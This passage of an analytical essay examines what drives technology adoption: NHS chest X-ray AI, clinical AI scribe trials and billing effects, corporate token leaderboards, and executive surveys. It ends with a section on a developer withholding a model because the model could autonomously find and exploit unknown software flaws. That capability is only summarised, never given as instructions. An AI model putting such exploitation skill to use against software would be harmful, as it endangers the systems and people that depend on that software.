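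These purchases did not clearly break NICE's rule. A special fund may well count as non-core money, and NICE describes plans for the winning hospitals to fill the gaps in the evidence by evaluating the software in use. But Koenig's warning about trials of plasma exchange applies here, because hospitals that have connected the software to their image systems will find it easier to leave it on.

In February 2026 ministers again referred chest X-ray software to NICE, "subject to further evidence". It was a candidate for a new programme under which the NHS will fund a few technologies everywhere, as it does medicines. The LungIMPACT results followed in March. In June the government called the software "proven" and announced £20 million to extend it from the half of English trusts that already had it to all of them by 2029.

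*AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* credits the software with a faster diagnosis or all-clear for more than 4 million people. Its main evidence is that specialists now analyse scans in an average of 4 days, compared with 8 days "for the most complex cases previously". An average for all cases would naturally be shorter than the time for the most complex ones, and hospitals may have made other changes over the same period. Faster reporting is also the only gain LungIMPACT found, and it did not lead to earlier diagnosis.

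LungIMPACT did not compare hospitals with and without the software, so it may still prove worthwhile, for example by finding cancers that specialists miss. That comparison will be much harder once every trust has the software. Researchers could still switch it off on randomly chosen days, if hospitals that had come to rely on it agreed.

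## AI scribes in the clinic: fast adoption for a real complaint

English hospitals bought chest X-ray software before anyone had shown that it shortened the wait for a diagnosis. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, fit the claim that availability drives deployment less well, because researchers had documented the problem before the product existed. American doctors spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every 8 hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). Earlier research had linked time spent on electronic records, especially outside working hours, to burnout. Nearly half of American doctors have burnout, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

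Electronic health records, an older technology, created part of this need. They spread through American medicine after a 2009 law promoted them, and they gave doctors more to type. Some clinics hired human scribes, who reduce doctors' time in the record but are expensive and hard to recruit. A fair test of an AI scribe therefore compares it with both a doctor typing alone and a doctor with a human scribe.

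With the patient's consent, an AI scribe records the conversation and separates the speakers. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, then turns the transcript into a structured note. According to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, the clinician is supposed to review, edit and sign the draft. Older dictation software typed whatever the doctor said, but an AI scribe has to choose what belongs in the note. Medical Economics (2026) describes a patient who mentions chest pain, talks about a grandchild's soccer game and five minutes later mentions being short of breath. The scribe puts the two symptoms together and leaves out the soccer game.

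Health systems took up scribes within about three years. The five academic centres that Rotenstein and colleagues studied began introducing them in June 2023. *Beyond human ears* reports that more than 7,000 physicians at one health system used them in over 2.5 million consultations within 14 months. UW Health in Wisconsin expanded from 66 clinicians in a trial that ended in March 2025 to 556 by January 2026, and planned to reach 800. In Europe, *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,295 clinicians using one company's product. UCLA Health says that health systems often adopted scribes without rigorous evaluation.

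Many doctors who have an AI scribe seldom use it. Rotenstein and colleagues had usage data for 1,357 adopters, of whom only 577 used the tool for at least half their notes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that doctors in one emergency department used a scribe for 11.2 per cent of eligible patients, and that a tenth of the users accounted for 70.5 per cent of that use. Complaints about paperwork may be widespread, but far fewer doctors want this particular remedy.

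### What the trials found

The first randomised trial took place at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), over two months from November 2024. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to its rival Nabla, or to their usual way of working. The average time per note fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49. It also fell by 18 seconds in the group without a scribe, so Nabla itself saved about 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes over a day of 20 patients.

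Physicians used the scribes in only about 30 per cent of visits, so the average probably understates the time a scribe saves when a doctor uses it. If all the time saved came from notes that Nabla drafted, it saved about 78 seconds on each. Nabla reduced writing time by 9.5 per cent (confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2 per cent). DAX reduced it by 1.7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

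The doctors in both groups had the same complaint, but only one product measurably saved them time. Their need was a good reason to run the trial, but it was not enough to conclude that either product would help. The trial also does not establish that Nabla is the better of the two, because the margins of error overlap.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a stepped-wedge trial at UW Health, in which 66 clinicians were randomly assigned to start using an AI scribe in one of three waves. The trial compared clinicians who had started with those still waiting. Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes, in the published estimate. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* rounds this up to 30 minutes.

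The Wisconsin trial had two main outcomes, burnout and professional fulfilment. Burnout fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1 to 35.4 per cent. Fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (p = 0.04), but this was not statistically significant because the investigators had split the usual 0.05 threshold between the two outcomes, leaving 0.025 for each.

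At UCLA, burnout scores improved by about 7 per cent in both scribe groups, including the DAX group, which saved no measurable time, so something other than saved time must explain the improvement there. Wisconsin clinicians said in interviews that they could attend to the patient and had less to hold in their heads, and this may well be the main benefit. Rebecca Mishuris, a co-author of the five-centre study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time saved is unlikely to account fully for changes in burnout. But the doctors in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, and they rated their own exhaustion. Enthusiasm for a new tool could improve such ratings for a while, as hope seems to have done for some plasma exchange patients.

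Doctors particularly resent finishing notes at home, but the evidence that AI scribes reduce this work is weak. After the Wisconsin investigators removed extreme values produced by their method of calculation, the fall in after-hours work was 0.19 hours a day, with a confidence interval that reached zero. Rotenstein and colleagues found a drop of about 3 minutes per 8 scheduled hours, which was also not significant in their main analysis. Their study was not randomised but was much larger, comparing 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,772 who did not. Adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation per 8 scheduled hours, and those who used the scribe for at least half their visits spent 27 minutes less, though these heavy users may be the people the tool suits best.

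Studies with weaker designs reported much larger benefits than the trials did. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that scribes reduced documentation time by 69 per cent in simulated consultations. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout among clinicians in six health systems fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent within 30 days, but the study had no comparison group. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, found 13 studies of scribes and workload, two of them randomised trials, and rated the evidence on time saved as low certainty.

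Fewer studies compare AI scribes with human ones. In one emergency department, doctors treating adults spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. The comparison was not randomized, but the gap is large enough to matter to a hospital considering replacing human scribes with AI.

Errors were common enough to need watching. UCLA physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", mostly omissions and wrong pronouns, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. These reports cover only the errors that doctors noticed. Omissions are easy to miss because the doctor has to remember what is not on the page. Brady (2026) warns of lawsuits over hard-to-detect mistakes in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*. In Wisconsin, a language model rated 7,966 notes an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy,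 but that score is reassuring only to the extent that one AI system can catch another's mistakes.

The product can also change after the trial. Afshar and Baumann point out that the vendor may update the software without notice, so a scribe may not work the same way in week 15 as it did in week 2. UW Health therefore checks its usage and documentation data for sudden shifts.

### Fuller notes and higher bills

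American doctors who are paid by the visit bill more complex visits at higher levels, which pay more. Advisory Board (2026) describes how a scribe can increase the amount billed. A fuller note may justify level 4 or 5 for a visit the doctor would otherwise have billed lower. The scribe may also suggest codes the doctor would have left out. And a doctor who finishes notes sooner may see more patients, which is the only one of these changes that gives patients additional care.

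The best measurements show small increases in billing and patient numbers per doctor. In a study of 1,565 physicians and 1.2 million visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), reported by Digital Health Insights, physicians with scribes billed 1.81 more units of work a week, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare rates, and saw 0.80 more patients a week. Billing per visit also rose by 0.04 units, so the additional patients may not explain all of the increase in billing. UCSF says it is still unclear how much came from more services and how much from changes in coding. The physicians with scribes were voluntary early adopters at a single health system.

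Rotenstein and colleagues estimate $167 more revenue per clinician per month and 0.49 more visits per week. That is about two more visits a month, or roughly $79 of new revenue per added visit. Medicare pays about that much for an ordinary visit, so the added visits could account for nearly all the new revenue in their data.

Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports that the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, found one health system earning $1,004 more per provider per month, six times Rotenstein's estimate. Peterson's director, Caroline Pearson, said that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that scribes were raising coding intensity. Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI enabled scribing* examined claims from six health systems between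 2018 and 2024 and found that visits shifted towards the two highest billing levels, as TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* describes. But Medicare changed its rules for choosing a billing level in 2021, and scribes were rare until near the end of the period.

The largest figure comes from a Blue Cross Blue Shield study, which blames AI-assisted coding for $942 million in added costs through 2025 (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*). That figure covers hospital coding tools in general, not just scribes, and insurers have a financial interest in paying less. Companies that make billing tools blame the billing system instead (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

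Higher billing is not necessarily dishonest. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, observe that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions or understate how difficult a decision was, so a scribe may be recording work that doctors already did but didn't bill for. Wisconsin's results are consistent with this: professional coders scored the match between notes and billed diagnoses at 6.87 out of 10 with a scribe and 5.94 without. A good match shows that the note supports the bill, but not that it describes the visit accurately.

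The patient may get the same care at a higher price whether the new codes are accurate or inflated. Employers and workers then pay more through insurance premiums, and taxpayers pay more through public programmes. The full cost of a scribe includes any such increase as well as the subscription.

### Relief, revenue or rivalry

Clinicians' need clearly explains part of the adoption. Staff at the Cleveland Clinic, which introduced a scribe across the whole organisation, say that uptake has largely come from clinicians seeking relief from documentation. At four of Rotenstein's five centres, eligible doctors chose whether to have one. Scribes have also spread in England, where pay depends much less on how a doctor codes each visit. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* describes a rollout in general practices and hospitals there. Koenig used England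 in the same way to show that plasma exchange could spread without fees.

Revenue has become a more important selling point for scribes as the market has matured. Dai and colleagues note that in July 2025 Ambience Healthcare, a scribe company, advertised its product's effect on revenue, whereas earlier marketing had focused on saving doctors time. One reason is that basic transcription has become cheap. Doximity, an online network for doctors, gives its scribe away, so its competitors have to sell something more. An executive quoted in Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* said the added revenue "more than pays for" the software. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, a study of clinicians' online discussions, found several who doubted that scribes let them see more patients and who valued them for satisfying billing requirements.

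UW Health had a different financial reason for adopting AI scribes. It reduced the number of clinicians using virtual scribes, who are usually people working remotely, from 250 to 35 and saved $4.4 million. If the AI's notes are as good, this is a strong argument from need, because the organisation was already paying for this work and the AI scribe does it for less.

There is less direct evidence of rivalry between hospitals. Dai and colleagues warn health systems against overpaying "in a race to match competitors", but they offer no evidence comparable to the study of hospitals whose neighbours had bought surgical robots. They do describe a mechanism that would produce such a race. Since October 2025 the insurer Cigna has automatically lowered many high-level claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports them, and insurers can also cut their rates for everyone. If scribes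 raise a hospital's billing by 3 per cent and insurers respond by cutting rates by 3 per cent, a hospital with scribes ends up about where it began, minus the subscription, while a hospital without them loses 3 per cent. Each hospital therefore has a reason to buy, like the two hospitals that both ended up with ultrasound machines neither wanted.

None of these studies measures how much each motive contributed. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health is planning a study of Medicare claims to separate greater productivity from more intensive coding, which would at least show where the money comes from. The motive also matters when scribes fall short, because a hospital that bought them to relieve its doctors should cancel if the doctors are no less exhausted, while one that bought them for revenue has a reason to keep paying.

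### When the technique comes before the problem

Many clinical AI projects begin without a documented complaint. For *Exploring the complex nature of implementation of Artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (2025), Leenen, Hiemstra and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of AI projects at a large Dutch hospital, including doctors, data scientists and managers. Participants described projects that started with an inspiring example and the question of whether AI could do a particular task. Leenen and colleagues call this "tech-push", as opposed to "demand-pull", where users' needs drive the work.

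One doctor said his team was already working with AI and thought it might improve diagnosis in another group of patients, but there turned out to be little room for improvement in that group. Another worried about software that looks for bowel polyps. He said about 90 per cent of polyps are benign, so an inaccurate tool would lead doctors to overdiagnose and overtreat. A researcher complained that companies look for profit while clinicians want to know how best to help the patient.

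Participants, however, found it hard to say what they needed from AI until they had used some, because they did not know what it could do. This is a fair defence of some technology push, since a hospital that waited for precise requests might never try anything. Some needs were still obvious. One doctor had waited until midnight for a radiologist's results, and another liked the idea of a second check when he read images half asleep.

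Most of these projects ended as proofs of concept and never reached patients, often because nobody had planned the steps after publication. Ali, Prikshat and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 experts about predictive tools for *Understanding AI adoption in healthcare organisations* and similarly concluded that technical qualities matter only when an organisation's skills and the rules on accountability fit them. At the Dutch hospital, the availability of AI led to research but much less deployment, which counts against a strong version of the technological imperative. Scribes spread so much faster partly because they addressed an existing complaint and fitted into work that doctors were already doing. The accounts from the Dutch hospital show how technology push happens, but thirteen people at one hospital are too few to show how common it is.

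### When waiting comes to seem wrong

Even where the need is genuine, a new tool can change what people consider necessary. The anthropologist Roanne van Voorst (2025), in *"No longer morally justifiable" temporal dynamics of care*, studied radiologists in Scandinavia and the Netherlands as part of a project that had interviewed 50 physicians. One Scandinavian hospital had an AI system that marked organs and tumours on cancer patients' scans in about 15 minutes, a task that took a doctor four hours by hand.

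A radiologist there told her that, now they knew how fast the AI was, "it's simply not morally justifiable to wait for a human doctor". A year earlier, the job had normally taken four hours. Doctors who gave plasma exchange came to feel that withholding it was wrong after many sessions had made it routine. These radiologists seem to have reached a similar conviction largely from knowing how fast the machine could work.

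Some patients did benefit, because the hospital could schedule treatment on the day of diagnosis, which had sometimes taken two days. But the doctors did not see more patients. They had hoped to spend the time they saved talking to the ones they had, but they spent it checking the drawings, which went wrong when a patient was obese or lay on her side, and uploading images for several hours a week to improve the system. They also acknowledged that a few hours of drawing would probably make no meaningful difference for a patient with advanced cancer.

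The greatest risk was to training. Radiologists learn to recognise errors by making drawings themselves, and everyone van Voorst interviewed considered this practice crucial, even more so now that someone had to supervise the AI. Yet most expected it to disappear and did not think they could prevent that. Many also thought the loss was justified, because patients have to wait while trainees draw. They foresaw a wave of cancer patients that only AI could handle, though none could say how large it would be. Van Voorst notes that their forecasts closely matched the industry's marketing.

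Van Voorst writes that caregivers were adopting riskier practices, but much of her evidence concerns what they expected to accept, and trainees at the hospital were still drawing at the time. Her interviews are better evidence of how the doctors' reasoning had changed. They weighed the harm of waiting, which they could see in the waiting room, against a loss of skill that would show only years later. A hospital could test whether trainees who never draw miss more of the AI's errors, but only while some trainees still draw.

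*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* reports that UW Health bought its AI scribe licences for clinical use regardless of the trial, so a poor result could have stopped the expansion but not the purchase. Investigators later interviewed ten clinicians from the trial, and nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the health system took the scribe away.

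## Workplace AI targets and token leaderboards

At most of the medical centres that Rotenstein and colleagues studied, doctors decided for themselves whether to use an AI scribe. In early 2026, several large technology companies were pressing their staff to use AI tools, and at some of them employees could look up rankings of who used the most tokens. A token is a small piece of text that an AI model reads or writes, about three quarters of a word according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026).

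Model makers increasingly charge companies by the token, so the number of tokens used largely determines the bill. Workers use tokens quickly when they run an agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, because the agent may reread its instructions and files at each step. Using as many tokens as possible, regardless of the results, soon became known as tokenmaxxing.

### Meta, Amazon and Uber

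A Meta employee used company data to build a leaderboard of AI token use, named "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's AI model Claude. The leaderboard covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the 250 heaviest users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". The Information, a technology news site, revealed it on 6 April 2026 and reported that total use had passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days.

Sixty trillion tokens in a month is about 700 million per employee, or over 500 million words, so software must have done nearly all the reading and writing. The top user averaged 281 billion, roughly 400 times the mean. Munis (2026) calculates in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that this user could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. The company-wide cost is much less certain, though it would be $300 million at the same price. Gergely estimates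 in *'Tokenmaxxing' as a weird new trend* that it would be $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, which implies $15 per million, but thinks discounts could bring it closer to $100 million.

The leaderboard went down two days after the first report, according to Munis, though Gergely found it gone after one. Meta said it had not asked the employee to remove it. But the pressure to use AI came from higher up. In 2025, Meta's head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" the following year. Meta engineers told Gergely that people near the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, and that careless AI-generated code seemed to have caused some outages.

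In June, The Information reported that Meta planned to limit employees' token use, weeks after pushing them to adopt AI tools. Meta's memo, which went to about 6,000 staff according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026), described budgets and automatic alerts for sudden jumps in spending.

*'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report of 12 May that Amazon employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a ranking. The ranking, Kirorank, scored activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI platform for software developers. Amazon shut Kirorank down on 29 May, according to *'We may be flying blind'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that the leaderboard had begun with good intentions but that padded token counts had raised costs. "Please don't use AI just for the sake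 of using AI," he said. The Financial Times got these remarks from people who heard him, and HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* repeats them.

Like Meta, Amazon described its leaderboard as unofficial. Its statement, quoted in heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, said a group of employees had built it to show colleagues how AI could speed up their work. But Amazon had set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week. One employee admitted to cheating on the leaderboard after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated*. Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching the counts anyway.

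The claim that Uber spent its yearly AI budget in four months traces to an interview its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, gave to The Information in April. He said "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already", and the article placed this "a few months into 2026". Later reports give the figure as four months but disagree about which budget ran out. Angelo's *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (2026) specifies the budget for AI coding tools, while Quartz (2026), citing Business Insider, narrows it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) calls it the IT budget in one sentence and the AI budget in another. "IT budget" is probably a slip, since that budget would be far larger.

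Uber's overspent budget shows that its forecast was wrong, but not that the money was wasted. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, gave better evidence on waste. Uber had ranked its teams by how much they used AI tools, and Macdonald said in May that he could not connect the increased use to more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said, though he allowed that the company might be producing more.

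In June, Uber capped each employee's token spending at $1,500 a month to control costs. It also sent simpler tasks to cheaper models, limited the length of sessions and displayed the running cost on engineers' screens. By August its staff were making 9.4 times as many agent requests a week as in February, and total AI spending had not risen since April. Naga credited engineering and denied that Uber had restricted access, which is hard to reconcile with the cap. If Uber used up its annual budget by the end of April and then kept spending at April's rate, it would still spend at least three times that budget over the year.

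Agents now produce more than 70 per cent of Uber's code-change submissions, but this figure and the number of requests still measure use. Uber's engineers know the cost of a request much more precisely than they did in the spring. They have published less about how these requests benefit passengers or drivers.

### Why companies counted tokens

The value of a programmer's work is hard to measure. Several people contribute to a feature, customers may take months to respond to it, and nobody knows how quickly the team would have built it without AI. Token counts are precise and available for every employee every day, because the supplier needs them for billing. Wesley Paterson, a management consultant quoted by SHRM, an association of human resources managers, says that leaders who don't know which outcomes matter "measure what is easy to see".

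Jake Paul, an analyst also quoted there, thinks managers confused adoption with performance. Counting tokens per quarter can show whether staff are using a tool at all, but not how well they work. He compares the leaderboards to IBM's old practice of judging engineers by how many lines of code they wrote, which produced bloated software.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Before anyone published a ranking, heavy token use may have been a fair sign that an engineer had learned to work with agents. Once the ranking mattered, the easiest way to rise was to give an agent pointless work, so token counts were no longer a good sign of skill.

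Microsoft has had a token leaderboard since January. An engineer there, who was fairly new and worried about job security, told Gergely that they did not want the company's dashboards to show them using too little AI. So they asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, and waited ten times longer for the reply. They also had it prototype features they never meant to build and do jobs they could have done faster by hand. All of this is overuse in the strict sense, because a quicker, cheaper alternative was available.

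At Salesforce, engineers could see a minimum expected spend of $170 a month across two coding tools. They could exceed the maximum limits by pressing a button. Many looked up what their colleagues had spent and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone does this, the average rises each month even if the work stays the same.

Some companies had further reasons to welcome high use. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have invested heavily in AI, and Roytburg reports that nearly half of Amazon's recent profits came from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic. Nvidia sells the chips that process tokens, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

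A long-serving Meta engineer suspected another motive, that the company wanted to train its own coding model on records of its programmers working with AI. If so, even pointless sessions might have had some value to Meta, though records of people wasting tokens would make poor training data. The engineer offered no evidence beyond the company's incentive, and an employee's side project would have been an odd way to carry out such a plan.

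### The case for a crude target

Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought Amazon's reported tokenmaxxing was unhealthy, but he also made the best argument for pushing people to use AI. He said most people keep to their habits and won't try something new without an incentive. This is a serious problem with a general-purpose tool because, as participants in the Dutch hospital study found, nobody can list its uses in advance. A few months of wasted tokens could cost little compared with the value of what a company learns.

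Shopify, which makes software for online shops, is the most encouraging example. It built a token leaderboard in 2025, when AI coding tools were weaker and engineers had less reason to try them. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, looked at what the heaviest users were doing, which would have made it embarrassing for them to inflate their usage. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also cuts off access when someone's spending jumps within a day, and the employee can restore it if the jump was deliberate. These cutoffs have caught agents running out of control and exposed faults in Shopify's own systems.

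Thawar also found it more useful to look at whose tokens were the most expensive than at who used the most, since engineers with expensive tokens turned out to be doing difficult work. The evidence that the leaderboard helped is his own account, and Shopify had no comparison group. Still, his checks addressed the main weakness of the other rankings, where a high position counted as success before anyone had looked at the work.

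Supporters also point to how much the best users gain. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. If that is right, Meta paid twice as much for at least five times the output. By the same reasoning, Huang's engineer, who costs 50% more with tokens, has to produce 50% more to break even. But the productivity gain, unlike the invoiced spending, is Bosworth's estimate for one exceptional engineer. Scott Wu, head of the AI company Cognition, calls tokenmaxxing "directionally correct" but would rank engineers by what they produce (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards*).

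Nor does a rising bill prove that a company is wasting money. In *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (2026), Rogelberg cites a brief by the consultancy Bain, which found that the price of tokens halved over the year to December 2025 while consumption grew by 450 per cent. Spending would then have risen to

0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75

times its earlier level. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. A task that was not worth $10 of tokens may well be worth $5, so a sensible company buys more as the price falls. The waste is clearer when a cheaper alternative does the same job. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, complains that many companies use one of Anthropic's more capable models for everything, including writing emails.

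The companies changed course quickly. Meta went from running a leaderboard to planning limits in about two months, and Amazon closed its ranking 17 days after the Financial Times story. Bratton and Holmes report in *AT&T Throttles Some Employees' AI Usage as 'Tokenminimizing' Arrives* that AT&T, a telephone company, has also begun limiting some employees' access to a coding tool. Doctors kept ordering low-value back scans despite years of advice, but insurers paid for those scans, whereas these companies paid for the AI use they encouraged. That gives them a strong reason to cut expensive waste but only a weak one to cut cheap waste, since a pointless task that costs a few cents will not alarm the finance department.

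### What executives say about their motives

Surveys of executives give more direct evidence of why companies buy AI than leaderboards, which show how a few companies pushed their staff. IBM's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries, which IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics conducted between February and April 2025. Sixty-four per cent agreed that the risk of falling behind drives investment in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. The chief executives also said that only 25 per cent of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return over the previous few years, and that 16 per cent had spread across the whole enterprise.

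The 64 per cent agreed with a statement about "some technologies", although people often quote the figure as a finding about AI, so a chief executive could have agreed while thinking of one regretted purchase. About two thirds of the same executives said that they chose AI uses by expected return and that they had clear ways to measure it, and only 37 per cent thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow". These answers can all be true of one company if it calculates the return on most projects but skips that step when a competitor seems to be getting ahead.

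The 25 per cent figure is ambiguous too. A project that misses its expected return may still make money, and a company trying an unfamiliar tool should expect many failures. Three disappointing projects out of four would be a tolerable record for experiments. Whether the whole set was worth funding depends on how large the gains from the successful quarter were, which IBM's figures do not show.

In a second survey, IBM (2026) polled 2,000 senior technology executives from January to April 2026. Eighty per cent reported that their chief executive had ordered an AI transformation, while 11 per cent felt fully ready for the number of AI agents they expected to deploy within a year. Seventy-seven per cent said that adoption was growing faster than their ability to govern it, and 85 per cent couldn't fully see their AI spending in real time. These results support the view that the push often comes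 from the top. They may also reflect the respondents' position, since executives who have to run the systems have reason to say they need more time and money.

Boston Consulting Group surveyed nearly 12,000 frontline employees for its 2026 report on AI at work. According to Rogelberg, 42 per cent said regular use saved them about eight hours a week, but 66 per cent had received little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and half were not spending it on other strategic projects. David Martin, who leads the group's work on organisations, said many companies "just gave AI to everyone, regardless of position" and should now ask what the business case is. Asking that question would be close to a need-based review, although it would come after deployment.

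Gartner, a research and advisory firm, expects companies to spend nearly $207 billion on AI agent software in 2026, up from $86.4 billion in 2025. Angelo also reports Gartner's forecast that the cost to AI firms of running very advanced models will fall by 90 per cent between 2025 and 2030. Gartner does not expect this to make AI cheaper for customers, because agents use many more tokens per task and suppliers will keep part of the saving. These are forecasts of demand, and a company may spend more on agents because they work, because they are fashionable or because it does not know how to use fewer.

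IBM sells AI and consulting, Bain and Boston Consulting Group advise companies on adopting AI, and Gartner sells research to the same buyers. In the foreword to IBM's 2025 study, the company's vice-chairman Gary Cohn told leaders who weren't using AI and their own data that they were making "a conscious business decision not to compete". IBM was encouraging the fear that its own survey measured. These interests don't make the numbers false. A firm that sells help with difficult projects gains from reporting that adoption is both urgent and difficult, though a seller of AI might prefer to hide that three quarters of projects disappoint.

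Even an impartial survey of motives would be weak evidence of cause. Executives may not know why they approved a purchase, and they can use fear of rivals to excuse one that went badly. Even if 64 per cent of chief executives feel pressure to invest early, a survey cannot show whether they would have bought the same tools at the same time without it. The study of surgical robots gave stronger evidence because it observed what hospitals did after a neighbour bought one. A similar study of AI would test whether companies buy sooner after a direct competitor announces a purchase, and would need to account for competitors facing the same falling prices and the same salespeople.

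### Strong pressure and shallow use

Availability alone is not enough to produce deployment. Anyone with a web browser can try AI, yet only about a quarter of US businesses used it in late 2026, according to Census Bureau survey figures. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, also notes that deployment often lags behind what AI systems can do. The businesses using AI probably employ more than a quarter of workers, since the survey gives a corner shop the same weight as Amazon, but adoption is still far from universal.

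More capable AI can lead to less deployment if it costs more to secure. Suppose a company has three departments that would gain $40,000, $50,000 and $200,000 a year from an AI agent, and that securing the agent costs $20,000 a year in each. All three would benefit from using it. A new version increases every gain by half, to $60,000, $75,000 and $300,000. But it can act in more of the company's systems, so an attacker who took control of it could do more damage, and security costs rise to $80,000 per department. Only the third department would gain from upgrading. The other two would do better to keep the old version, and to stop using the agent if the supplier withdraws it. In a 2026 IBM survey, 59 per cent of technology executives named security and compliance among the main barriers to using agents more widely.

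Low adoption and strong pressure can coexist partly because they occur at different companies. The leaderboards appeared at firms with thousands of programmers, and AI agents are unusually well suited to coding. Most of these firms also build AI or have invested in it. Their experience is weak evidence about a plumbing business, which faces less pressure and may have less to gain.

Within a single company, the pressure can increase easy uses of AI without increasing difficult ones. A chief executive can buy licences and set a weekly target in an afternoon. It takes much longer to find out which tasks AI improves, connect it to the company's records, train people and check the results, and a target for weekly use doesn't reward any of that work. An employee who asks an AI one question on Friday meets Amazon's target as well as one who has reorganised a week's work around it. This would explain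 how 80 per cent of technology executives can report an order from the top while chief executives say that few projects have spread through the company. There was a similar gap on a small scale with scribes, since many doctors who had one seldom used it.

Some businesses that do not use AI have no need for it, while others would benefit but have not looked into it, which is underuse. The census figure does not distinguish between the two groups.

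A company could test whether its AI targets help by introducing them in some teams a few months before others, as UW Health did with its AI scribe, and comparing how much useful work each group completes. Amazon has moved slightly towards measuring useful work by replacing the token count with "normalised deployments", a measure of how regularly engineers use AI to write useful code. The measure still counts only work done with AI, so an engineer who solves a problem without it, or finds that the code was unnecessary, scores nothing.

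## AI companies deciding whether to release a model

Employees at Meta and Amazon could only use tokens on models that a developer had made available. Several developers held models back in 2026. That is unexpected if a capability creates pressure to use it, because the pressure should be strongest at the developers. They have just paid to create the capability, their staff are keen to try it, and they earn money when customers use it.

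Anthropic has the fullest record of such decisions. In April it announced that it would not make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, largely because the model was so good at breaking into computers. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that it had paused general release of new frontier models (the most capable of their time).

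### Claude Mythos Preview, from February to June

Anthropic's staff had an early version of the model from 24 February. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could, in testing and without human help, find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the developers did not know about. Because this skill can be used to attack software as well as repair it, Anthropic gave the model only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

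According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on catastrophic risk, did not require this restriction. The company had judged catastrophic risk to be low under the policy. Managers decided to hold the model back even though the policy allowed the company to sell it to anyone.

Anthropic's choice of partners came close to a test of need, because it asked who stood to benefit before it granted access. When it expanded the programme, it wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But the severity of an attack is not quite the same as a partner's capacity to benefit. A company with too few engineers to repair the flaws it already knows about gains little from a longer list, much as faster X-ray reports did little for patients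 who were still waiting for a CT scan.

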